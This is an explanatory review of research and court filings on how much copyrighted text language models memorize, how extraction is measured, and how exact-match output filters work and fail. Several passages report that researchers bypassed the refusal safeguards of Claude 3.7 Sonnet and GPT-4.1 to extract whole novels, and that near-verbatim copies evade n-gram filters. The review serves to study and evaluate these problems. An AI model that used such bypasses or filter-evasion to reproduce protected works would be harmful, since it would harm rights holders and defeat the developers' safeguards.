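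A systematic search that keeps several promising continuations at each step recovered 10.4 percent of the novel verbatim, using about as much computation as 20 random samples per window. That included 1.8 percent of the book that random sampling would be unlikely to produce in 100,000 attempts. Which extractions count as realistic therefore depends on the tester's method as well as the number of attempts.

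### The dispute over five-word matches

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported much higher figures for commercial models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 (trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples) to expand a plot summary into a full passage in an author's style. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books, by 47 authors, that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning examples came from other works by the same author, and for the other 51 they came only from Haruki Murakami's novels.

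The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and GPT-4o summarised each excerpt at half its length, keeping the order of the sentences. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 versions of each excerpt from its summary. The main measure, book memorization coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five consecutive words found in any of the outputs. Before calculating it, the researchers excluded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt.

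Coverage reached 85 to 90 percent for some books. It averaged 48.5 percent for the models fine-tuned on Murakami, 35.2 percent for those fine-tuned on the same author, and 7.4 percent for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models reproduced up to about 460 words in a row verbatim, while GPT-4o without fine-tuning never reproduced more than 26.

Cooper published a critique in September 2026, after people considering lawsuits had asked whether they could rely on the paper. Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction and considers it plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a great deal of hidden memorization, but objects to the coverage figure.

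The first problem is that a five-word match is far shorter than 37 words, and the software splits words at punctuation, so "don't" counts as two. The procedure also creates many chances for coincidental matches. For a book of 300 excerpts, the model generates 30,000 outputs, roughly 100 times as much text as the book, and the software searches the whole book for matches with each one. If "two cups on the table" appears in one output and six times in the novel, all six occurrences count as covered. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 percent even though no output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

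Cooper's other concern is that the prompts may reveal the text the model is being tested on. In an invented example, a summary in the prompt mentions a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the book contains the same eight words. The software counts this as memorization because the summary and the output share no run of five words, although the summary supplied nearly all the content.

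The researchers could have measured both effects by running the entire procedure on books published after the models' training ended and reporting the coverage. They did fine-tune the models on synthetic stories and test them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and they described the result as near-zero extraction. But GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3 percent before fine-tuning to 19.4 percent after, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. Cooper points out that coverage of 19.4 percent cannot be negligible in a control and also mean that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

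A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't cite Cooper's critique, but it includes a relevant breakdown of coverage by match length. In the Murakami experiments, 76.6 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. For models fine-tuned on the same author, the shares were 89.8 and 1.7 percent. Most of the average coverage therefore comes from the short matches that Cooper disputes. But runs of at least 50 words cover 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output, and 43.6 percent of *The Hunger Games*.

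The later version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Shared five-word runs give two unrelated books an average coverage of 0.9 percent. When Liu and colleagues compared a book with outputs the models wrote from summaries of a different book, the average was 11.1 percent, nearly a third of the average for models fine-tuned on the same author. The 11.1 percent can't include leakage from the prompt, because the summaries described the wrong book. Testing a book the models had never seen, with its own summaries, would measure both chance and leakage.

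To test for leakage, Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that shared more with their excerpts led to longer verbatim runs. Across 73,170 excerpt-model combinations, they found almost no correlation. But they used only the longest run for each excerpt, and the dispute is about short runs. The summaries contained, on average, 57 percent of the names in their excerpts, so Cooper's concern about reassembled phrases remains open.

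The long runs show that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text, including text by authors whose work was not used in the fine-tuning. An experiment on Llama 3.1 405B supports this by comparing the versions Meta released from before and after the model's training as a chatbot. The earlier version reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. Coverage fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent in the chatbot version, then rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent after fine-tuning on Murakami. The evidence is much weaker for the headline figure of 85 to 90 percent as an estimate of how much of a book the models have memorized.

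It is also weak evidence of what an ordinary user could obtain. The matches are scattered through other text, and finding them requires a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least $11,500.

### Can a model complete text it has never seen?

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite difficulty. If a model can complete a passage that was not in its training text, even a long match might not prove memorization.

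Researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on about 34 billion tokens of educational web pages and collected the passages each model could complete exactly. Each passage was 50 tokens long, with 25 as the prompt and 25 as the continuation. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 such passages. The researchers then deleted these passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them.

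Deleting only exact copies of a passage had left slightly different copies in place. The researchers searched the training text for a random selection of the passages the model could still complete and found near-duplicates of every one. One was a version of the US Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" inserted after "all men". When they instead deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the new model completed only about 1 percent of the target passages. These were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

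Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are effectively training text, so a model that completes such a passage has memorized it. This fits the 40 percent well. A matched comparison should screen out the predictable patterns in the remaining 1 percent, provided the controls include similar patterns. Liu and colleagues had already reached largely the same explanation. They found no case of a model independently composing a complex passage, though their largest model was small by current standards and their continuations were half as long as the 50-token convention requires.

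Their other experiment is more troubling for anyone who checks training data by searching it. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article and a Google blog post, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones, and in others they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. Fine-tuning on these copies taught models to reproduce the originals, often nearly word for word, although the copies shared no long run of tokens with them. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the originals when half the tokens in each copy were random.

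The scrambled copies contained the information in the original, so this is still memorization in the ordinary sense. But a developer who searched the training data for the article's exact wording would have found nothing. Exact searches can also miss copies that nobody deliberately altered. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that about 90 percent of the passages over 150 words that its models reproduced had no exact match in two large collections of web text. When the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13 percent had no match.

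## How much training text do models reproduce, and how often?

In 2025, researchers extracted nearly all of a novel from a commercial language model. A year later, OpenAI told a US court that its expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim copies of text from the publishers suing it. The researchers measured how much text a determined tester can extract from a model, while the expert measured how much ordinary users receive. Both results also depend on the minimum length that counted as a match.

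### Books from commercial models

For *Extracting books from production language models*, researchers at Stanford and Yale tried to extract the first Harry Potter book and twelve other books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave the model the first sentence or two of each book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more, so all the later text came from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

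| Model (company) | Share of the novel recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The shares are near-verbatim recall scores. To calculate them, a program joins nearby matches, drops short ones, joins the rest across wider gaps and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. Suppose a model reproduces 60 words of a 1,000-word story, gets one word wrong, reproduces 45 more, replaces eight words and then reproduces another 30. The program joins the first two runs across the one-word gap and adds the third across the eight-word gap. The words in the gaps don't count, so 135 of the story's 1,000 words match and the score is 13.5 percent. If the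 second gap were 12 words long, the program would keep the last 30 words separate and discard them, and the score would fall to 10.5 percent.

The rule can miss heavy copying. A model that changed three words after every 15 would keep 83 percent of the original but score zero. The gaps would be too wide for the first round of joining, and the first cut would then remove the runs because they were too short.

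Most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. Most of the exceptions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced more than 94 percent of four books, two in copyright (*Harry Potter* and *1984*) and two in the public domain (*Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*), and at least 32 percent of three others. None of the four models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance by Courtney Milan. The researchers chose most of the thirteen books because Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized them heavily, so the models would probably reproduce less of a random selection.

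A low percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. The 4.0 percent of *Harry Potter* that GPT-4.1 reproduced is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3 percent of the much longer *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700. Each would fill roughly a dozen printed pages.

GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output followed the book's opening scene. The novel describes a figure as "gaunt and hard as old bones", and the model described one as "tall and gaunt, its armor pale as bone". The researchers did not count this as extraction. They noticed that all four models often filled the gaps between copied passages with the right characters and plot, but didn't measure how often.

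The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly reported the best run. They also aren't upper limits on what can be extracted. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the researchers could reach other memorized text by starting from the openings of later chapters. As expected, none of the four models could continue the opening of a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their training had ended, but the researchers used only this one book as a control.

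All four models date from 2025. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product. On 9 December, the researchers found their procedure still worked on some of the systems. The percentages apply to the versions tested, and newer models may reproduce more or less.

### Models that anyone can download

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues had the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, so they could choose the decoding rule and read the probability of every token. Commercial services withhold most of this access, and companies train their chat models to answer users instead of simply continuing a text. Extraction through a commercial service will therefore tend to recover less text than the model has memorized.

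The scores from the two kinds of experiment are not directly comparable. Llama's 0.992 for *Harry Potter* comes from comparing the whole output with the whole book, without discarding short matches. The researchers could do this because the output was almost identical to the book. The commercial models' outputs contained much more text that wasn't in the book, so counting every short match would have included coincidences in their scores.

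In the open-weight experiments, models reproduced far less text from most of the 200 books than from *Harry Potter*. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* suggests that further training can make models reproduce more, but its results are disputed.

### What an exact count misses

A test that looks only for exact matches undercounts memorization even with full access to the model's weights, as Llama 1 13B's variants of a *Great Gatsby* passage showed. To measure the undercount, Cooper and colleagues estimated the total probability of all close variants of a passage.

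Random sampling is an expensive way to do this, because estimating a chance of 0.1 percent reliably takes about 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers instead ran a systematic search, which costs about as much as 20 attempts and works as follows:

1. Start from the prompt and list the 40 most likely next tokens.
2. Extend the text with each of them and keep the 20 most probable results.
3. Extend each of those 20 in the same way, again keep the best 20, and repeat until the continuation is 50 tokens long.
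4. Compare the finished continuations with the original, and add up the probabilities of those within the allowed number of edits.

The search can miss variants but counts only real ones, so the total is a lower bound. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 7B, the total was 89.4 percent of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

By allowing small edits, the method counted 2.57 percent of Wikipedia passages as extractable from OLMo 2 32B, about four-fifths more than the 1.42 percent counted from exact matches alone. Both figures use the usual minimum probability of 0.1 percent.

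The gap can be much wider for individual passages, some of which had no chance of an exact match but a more than 85 percent chance of a near-verbatim one. This can happen when a single token of the original is never among the 40 that the model chooses from, for instance because the model always writes a different kind of dash. A test for exact matches would classify such a passage as safe, although a user who prompted the model with the preceding text would nearly always get a near-verbatim copy.

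### What ordinary requests bring out

All of these tests prompt the model with the opening of a known text, which few users do. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested everyday requests instead. They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts, such as one for a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on setting up a web server, and gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies don't publish their training text, so the researchers searched for matches in ten terabytes of web pages collected up to March 2022. They counted any matching string of at least 50 characters, about eight words, and excluded text that the prompt had supplied.

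On average, between 7 and 15 percent of a model's output lay inside such strings. Explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia-style articles averaged more than 27 percent. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of a response already existed online, often in pieces from several sources.

Eight-word matches include stock phrases, so the researchers needed to know how much overlap to expect from a writer who isn't copying. They collected short stories, film reviews and explanations that people had posted online after the models' training ended. The median overlap was zero for the human texts and as high as 7.5 percent for the models, but the human average for film reviews was above 7 percent because some reviewers had plagiarised whole passages. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the gap between humans and models, since informal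 writing such as forum posts and reviews probably contains fewer stock phrases than a chatbot's polished prose.

In a second comparison, which bears more directly on memorization, the researchers asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after the end of training. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so having seen coverage of an event made a large difference. But more than half of the overlap remained when the models couldn't have seen any coverage. This remaining overlap comes from common phrasing or from older articles on similar subjects.

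The rates were similar in two public collections of real conversations, although those conversations were with older models. Prompts that encouraged originality lowered the average overlap, but models still occasionally copied very long passages.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Much larger searches of real conversations come from the lawsuits against OpenAI. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a brief of 23 October 2026, said its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in 20 million conversations, or one for every 833,000 conversations (0.00012 percent). OpenAI had already given the figure in September, in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The figure is one party's evidence in the case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,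 US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported on 2 November that the judge had yet to rule.

The meaning of the count depends on what the expert treated as verbatim. In the passage that gives the number, OpenAI doesn't say how long a match had to be or whether a changed comma ruled it out. The longest matches it cites were 29 and 43 words. Only the longer one would meet the 37-word convention used in extraction research, and neither would count under near-verbatim recall.

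According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates, from 0.000002 percent of conversations (one in 50 million) for *The Intercept* to 0.00011 percent (about one in 900,000) for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group. Part of the difference may reflect how much text each expert was looking for, since the *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles.

In the book authors' parallel case, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 "verbatim or near-verbatim" instances in the same 20 million conversations. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. The plaintiffs searched a larger sample and found 31. For the news case, PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports a combined total of 68 alleged instances from the two sides' opening expert reports.

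| Text searched for | Who searched | Conversations | Instances | Per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 12 |
| News articles | Experts on both sides, combined | 108 million | 68 | 6.3 |
| 212 books | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 7 |
| 212 books | The authors' side | 108 million | 31 | 2.9 |

All four counts come from OpenAI's filings, even the counts that describe its opponents' work. Still, the plaintiffs had every reason to look for much higher rates, and their searches didn't produce them.

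Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce text. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. For 19 articles, the expert used prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, and ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3 percent of their content. Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and the publisher Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, along with non-public versions of the models. OpenAI says these experts obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those. If the rate for the *Times* alone were 2.5 percent, the experts would have obtained parts of about 150,000 of its articles.

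In the authors' lawsuit, the plaintiffs' expert sent 5.3 million prompts, most containing passages from the books. The longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62 percent of the novel. This doesn't contradict GPT-4.1's score of zero on the same book, because the lawsuit covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini but not GPT-4.1.

### The dispute over the sample

In July 2026 the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They say OpenAI deleted or replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected, and that the replacements left too few in which ChatGPT had searched the web. They also object to the redactions. The first version of the sample had 19 billion, and the magistrate judge called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week before the end of fact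 discovery, the stage when the parties collect evidence. The publishers say this version still hid many of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search. The motion was still pending in September.

Only a very selective loss of conversations would change the order of magnitude of the count of 24. If the missing tenth had contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest, the full sample would have had about 46 instead of 24, and the rate would still be below one in 400,000. Sampling error is also modest, because a random sample with 24 instances is consistent with a true average of roughly 15 to 36.

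The redactions could matter more because they affect the whole sample. A search for an unbroken run of words misses a copied passage if a program has removed a name from the middle of it. News articles contain many names, so the redactions would hide copies that the experts were looking for. The public figures do not show how many copies the search missed for this reason, if any.

OpenAI's safeguards also affect what appears in the logs, because the company trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their outputs. The 24 instances are therefore evidence about ChatGPT as a product, and much weaker evidence about what its models have memorized. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter. Searching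 those logs would come closer to showing what the models produce when nothing checks their output.

### Why both results can be true

The rate of copying in ordinary use is the product of two quantities:

rate in the logs = share of conversations that invite the text × chance that the model reproduces it when invited

Every prompt in the extraction experiments asks for the text, so the experiments measure something close to how often a model reproduces text when invited to. The logs show only the product of that rate and the share of conversations that invite the text. If one conversation in 100,000 invites the text of a publisher's article, the sample contains 200 such conversations, and 24 copies would mean that ChatGPT reproduced text in 12 percent of them. If one in 10,000 does, there are 2,000, and the figure is 1.2 percent. The count of 24 is consistent with both rates. A model that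 had memorized thousands of articles would leave few copies in the logs if people mostly asked it for other things.

The extraction results have the opposite limitation. They show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce nearly all of *1984*, but not whether any customer ever received a page of the book.

A low rate can still add up over many conversations. At the rate OpenAI reports, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim copies of the publishers' text, most of them probably short. News Plaintiffs say there are tens of billions of stored ChatGPT logs.

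Aerni and colleagues also studied ordinary use, but their figures are far higher than OpenAI's. About 2.5 percent of the model outputs they examined contained a copied string of at least 100 characters, or about 17 words. Their figures are higher mainly because they searched for matches anywhere in ten terabytes of web text, whereas OpenAI's expert searched only for one group of publishers' articles. A sentence copied from a software manual would therefore count only in the broader search. The tutorial on setting up a web server produced the longest copy in their study.

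### The same outputs under different minimum lengths

The measured rate of copying also depends on the minimum match that counts as copying. Within each group of rows below, the material is the same and only the counting rule changes.

| Material | What counts as a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in Aerni and colleagues' tests | 30 characters or more found on the web | Almost all outputs |
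| | 100 characters or more | About 2.5% |
| | 1,000 characters or more | About 0.01% |
| Matches with 212 books in 20 million conversations | Any match that OpenAI's expert counted | 14 |
| | 37 words or more | 2 |
| | 100 words or more | 1 |
| Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B | Exact match of 50 tokens | 1.42% |
| | Small edits allowed | 2.57% |

In the first group, raising the minimum length that counts as copying from 30 to 1,000 characters cuts the share of outputs with copied text from nearly all to one in 10,000. No length in that range sharply separates harmless overlap from regurgitation. Aerni and colleagues chose 50 characters as a compromise after finding that strings of that length included both rare memorized text and common idioms.

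A small count can depend heavily on the minimum match length. Of the 14 book matches, two meet the 37-word convention and one meets the 100-word minimum. None of these counts is wrong. A 30-word match with a novel is weak evidence of memorization when it comes from a search of 95 million outputs. But if the 30 words are distinctive, the user has still received a copied sentence, which a 37-word minimum excludes.

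The rate also depends on the denominator. OpenAI divides the 14 matches by 20 million conversations to get 0.00007 percent. Dividing by the 95 million outputs in those conversations gives about 0.000015 percent. Dividing by only the conversations in which someone asked about one of the 212 books would give a much higher rate.

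## What do output filters based on exact matching block, and what do they miss?

A company can reduce how often users see copied text by putting an output filter between the model and the user. The simplest filters search for exact matches. The developer splits the texts that should not appear in answers into overlapping n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters, and stores them in an index. Software then splits the model's output in the same way and looks up each n-gram in the index to find any that also occur in the protected texts.

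The invented sentence about the old lamp, for example, contains nine five-word runs. The near-copy that changes two of its words keeps three of those runs, so a filter with a five-word index would catch the copy, but one with an eight-word index would not.

When the filter finds a match, it can discard the answer and have the model write another. This works badly for heavily memorized text, because if a model gives a passage a 95 percent probability, 19 out of 20 new attempts will reproduce it. The filter can also act during generation by blocking any token that would complete a listed n-gram. Other designs send the answer to a second model for rewriting, or let the text through with a link to its source.

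### Storing billions of phrases

The index can be very large, since a text of a million tokens contains almost a million different ten-token runs. Many filters therefore use a Bloom filter, a compressed index that records which n-grams are in a collection without storing the n-grams themselves.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, software runs it through several hash functions, formulas that each turn text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new n-gram, it computes the positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the n-gram is certainly not in the collection, because adding it would have set them all to 1. If all of them are 1, the n-gram is probably in the collection, but other n-grams may have set those bits. A Bloom filter therefore produces false positives but no false negatives for the n-grams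 the developer has added.

The false positive rate depends on the number of bits per stored item, b, and the number of hash functions, k:

false positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−k/b))^k

With ten bits per n-gram and seven hash functions, each bit has about a 50.3 percent chance of being 1. An n-gram outside the collection gets a false hit only if all seven of its bits are 1, which has a probability of about 0.503^7, or 0.8 percent. At this setting, a billion n-grams take up 1.25 gigabytes.

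At a false-hit rate of 0.8 percent, a 500-token answer, which contains 491 ten-token runs, will produce about four false hits on average. A filter that acted on every hit would therefore stop almost every answer. Requiring several hits in a row solves most of this problem. The figures below assume that false hits occur independently.

| Consecutive hits required | Chance of a false alarm at any one position | Share of 500-token answers with at least one false alarm |
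|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.007% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.00006% | 0.03% |

Requiring three consecutive hits on ten-token runs also raises the minimum match to 12 tokens, so the filter no longer catches a copied phrase of ten or eleven. A developer can compensate by indexing shorter runs and requiring more consecutive hits. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) indexes runs of 25 characters, so a copied stretch of 50 characters produces 26 hits in a row. False positives in the Bloom filter will practically never produce that many in a row.

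Longer runs of hits help less against common phrases, because those phrases really are in the index. The hits in a run may also come from different documents. If one article contains the first half of a sentence and another contains the second half, with enough overlap between them, the software can report one long quotation that appears in neither. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it catches passages that a model has stitched together from copied pieces.

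### Filters in products

In June 2022, GitHub added a filter to Copilot that let programmers block suggestions matching public code. In *Preview* (2022), published that November, GitHub conceded that blocking did not suit every use and announced tools that would show programmers where similar code appears and under what licence.

Users or their employers now choose whether to block Copilot suggestions that match public code. If they block them, GitHub hides suggestions that match or nearly match public code in most Copilot products. If they allow them, GitHub links to the files that contain the code and names the licence if it finds one. GitHub reports that matches typically occur in less than one percent of suggestions.

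Microsoft offers a similar check to companies that build products on its cloud service. Shao (2024) announced its general release in September 2024, after a preview that began in November 2023. The check compares a model's output with an index of other people's text. Microsoft sets a different minimum match length for each kind of material, as low as eleven words for song lyrics. The service only flags a match, and the customer's software then blocks or revises the text.

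Google discloses less. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists RECITATION among the reasons a Gemini model may stop writing, and explains that the content may be a recitation from a source. A response can also carry citations, which mark where the quoted text begins and ends and give its web address, title and licence. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* adds only that the output "may resemble certain data", and advises developers to make their prompts more distinctive and raise the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Neither page gives a minimum length or identifies the texts that outputs are compared with. According to *How Gemini Code Assist works*, Google's coding assistant cites a source when it quotes "at length", and users can block suggestions that match cited sources.

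| Filter | Minimum match | Reference collection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | About 150 characters, including surrounding code | Public repositories on GitHub | Hides the suggestion, or shows it with its source |
| Microsoft, news | More than 200 characters | News, magazine and blog articles | Flags the text for the customer |
| Microsoft, web pages | More than 200 characters | webmd.com only | Flags the text for the customer |
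| Microsoft, lyrics | More than 11 words | Songs | Flags the text for the customer |
| Microsoft, recipes | 40 characters of anecdote or creative description | Recipes | Flags the text for the customer |
| Microsoft, code | No length given | GitHub code up to 6 April 2023 | Flags the code for the customer |
| Google Gemini | No length given | Not identified | Stops the output or adds a citation |

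Two hundred characters of English is about 34 words, close to the 37 words conventionally used in extraction research. But these companies aren't trying to prove memorization, and their limits vary by type of work because eleven words make up much more of a song than of a news article.

Microsoft also sets conditions that a character count can't check, because applying them takes some judgment of meaning and context as well as an index. A short excerpt from a news article is acceptable if it is relevant to the user's question and not a substantial part of the article. A summary must be brief and factual and not closely paraphrase the original. Microsoft treats more than 200 characters "substantially similar" to an article as harmful, even if they aren't verbatim.

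### Works that nobody indexed

An exact-match filter cannot catch copied text that is missing from its index. Copilot's index leaves out private repositories and any code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it also lacks recent code and code that its owner deleted before the last refresh. Microsoft's code index is more than three and a half years old. Microsoft's four categories of text do not include novels, although one of its example scenarios mentions excerpts from books.

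A developer who has the model's training text could index all of it, but the index grows with the collection. Ippolito and colleagues calculated that a Bloom filter for every ten-token run in the 800-gigabyte Pile would take up 40.5 gigabytes. They cut this to 1.6 gigabytes by keeping only runs that recur. This is sensible because repeated text is the most likely to be memorized, but the smaller filter cannot block text that the model memorized from only a few copies. A much larger training set of ten trillion tokens could contain nearly ten trillion different runs, which would need 12.5 terabytes at ten bits each.

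A larger index also blocks more harmless text. In Aerni and colleagues' tests of everyday requests, a filter that indexed all their web pages would have blocked one answer in 40 with a 100-character limit and almost every answer with a 30-character limit. A developer can index everything and set a high limit, or index selected works and set a lower one.

The second choice makes protection depend on who supplied their work. The filter would cover a newspaper that gives the developer its archive, but not a novelist who has never heard of it. However, a developer can add a work to the index on the day its owner complains, without retraining the model.

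### Near-copies pass through

Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that some copying remains even when a filter has a complete index and blocks every n-gram in it. Before the model wrote each token, their filter checked whether the token would complete a ten-token run from the index. If so, the filter set the token's probability to zero and the model chose another.

The filter was tested on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, using passages from the models' own training text. It made outputs that would otherwise have been close copies much less similar to the training text, and changed other outputs very little. But many of the filtered outputs were still recognisable copies. After the filter blocked a token, the model often produced a close alternative, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or a different punctuation mark, and then returned to the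 original wording. Many of the remaining close matches were lists of numbers.

An output can pass an exact-match filter and still be nearly verbatim. Suppose a filter blocks any ten-token match, so a model reproducing a 50-token passage has to change every tenth token. The output passes, yet 45 of its 50 tokens match the original. Its five edits are within the loosest tolerance that Cooper and colleagues use to count near-verbatim extraction, and its BLEU score is about 0.76, just above the 0.75 that Ippolito and colleagues treat as memorized.

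The researchers found the same weakness in Copilot's filter at the time. Memorized code got past it when the code contained small errors or changed capitalization, and the model sometimes made these changes unprompted. How much copying an exact-match filter misses depends on the model and the passages. Counting near-copies as much as doubled the researchers' measured rate of memorization, so in the worst case an exact-match filter would have missed half of the copying.

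Normalization closes part of this gap, but it doesn't catch substituted words or renamed variables. Matching shorter n-grams catches more of these changes but also blocks more ordinary phrases, and a full paraphrase may share no run of words with the original. Detecting a paraphrase requires comparing meaning, so developers have turned to embeddings.

### Rewriting the copied parts

Zhang and colleagues proposed a design called BloomScrub, which rewrites the copied parts of an answer:

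1. The model writes its answer.
2. Software checks every run of 25 characters against a Bloom filter of the protected texts, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and joins consecutive hits into quotations.
3. If a quotation reaches a set length, such as 50 characters, a second model receives the answer with a list of the copied quotations and rewrites it.
4. The software checks the new version, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed number of times.
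5. If a long quotation still remains, the system can refuse to answer.

With refusals switched on, no answer can contain an exact quotation from the indexed texts longer than the limit. A Bloom filter never misses a stored n-gram, so the software will find any verbatim quotation of 25 characters or more from those texts. If the rewriting model fails to remove it, the system withholds the answer. This guarantee does not cover paraphrase, copies with a change every few words, or works outside the index.

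To test the design, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 *New York Times* articles, and separately on 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. This made copying much more common than it would be in an ordinary chatbot. They gave each model the first 200 tokens of an article and asked it to continue. They also asked each model factual questions about the articles and scored its answers from 0 to 100 percent by their overlap with the correct ones.

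| Method | Longest run copied, *Times* | Longest run copied, CNN and *Daily Mail* | Factual score, *Times* | Factual score, CNN and *Daily Mail* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 542 characters | 314 characters | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| Blocking token by token | 73 characters | 164 characters | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| BloomScrub without refusals | 54 characters | 50 characters | 47.8% | 27.7% |

Without a filter, around 20 percent of the continuations contained a quotation longer than 100 characters from somewhere in the collection. BloomScrub reduced that share to zero for the *Times* and 0.1 percent for the other collection. Factual accuracy barely fell, because the rewriting model could express the same facts in other words. Blocking token by token lowered it by two to three points.

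Shorter quotations were harder to remove. Without refusals, 10.9 percent of the *Times* continuations and 5.6 percent of those from the other collection still contained a quotation longer than 50 characters. Turning on refusals brought both figures to zero by withholding answers, including roughly one in nine for the *Times*. The average relevance score, on a five-point scale, fell from 2.9 to 2.6 for the *Times* and from 3.3 to 3.1 for the other collection.

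Many of the quotations that remained after rewriting contained long names. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is 62 characters long, and no rewriting model can shorten it without making the answer less precise. A strict 50-character limit would withhold an otherwise original answer for naming the church. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could adjust the limit to the context.

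The design also takes extra time and computing power, since each rewrite is another call to a language model and lower limits require more rewrites. Users cannot see the answer until the last check finishes. But the design works with any model, including one a company can reach only through a commercial service, because it needs only the finished text.

### Filters that need no index

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without a list of protected works. It pairs the model people want to use with a smaller one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Because the smaller model was not trained on the protected novels, it cannot have memorized them. At each token, the method blends the two models' probabilities, staying as close as possible to the larger model without moving further from the smaller one than a set budget allows.

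The blend is a weighted geometric mean:

blended probability ∝ (small model's probability)^w × (full model's probability)^(1 − w)

The software then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The weight w is 0 when the models agree closely enough to stay within the budget, and it rises when they diverge. Suppose the full model is reproducing a novel and gives the next token a probability of 99 percent, while the small model gives it 1 percent. If we simplify by treating all other tokens as a single alternative, equal weights give each option 50 percent. If this happened at every step, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row would fall from about 60 percent to about one in a quadrillion.

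Ordinary sentences use little of the budget because the two models mostly agree on them, and the software saves the rest for later. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt itself looks memorized, based on the tokens to which the full model assigns a much higher probability than the small one does. The researchers added this because copying tended to begin early in a continuation.

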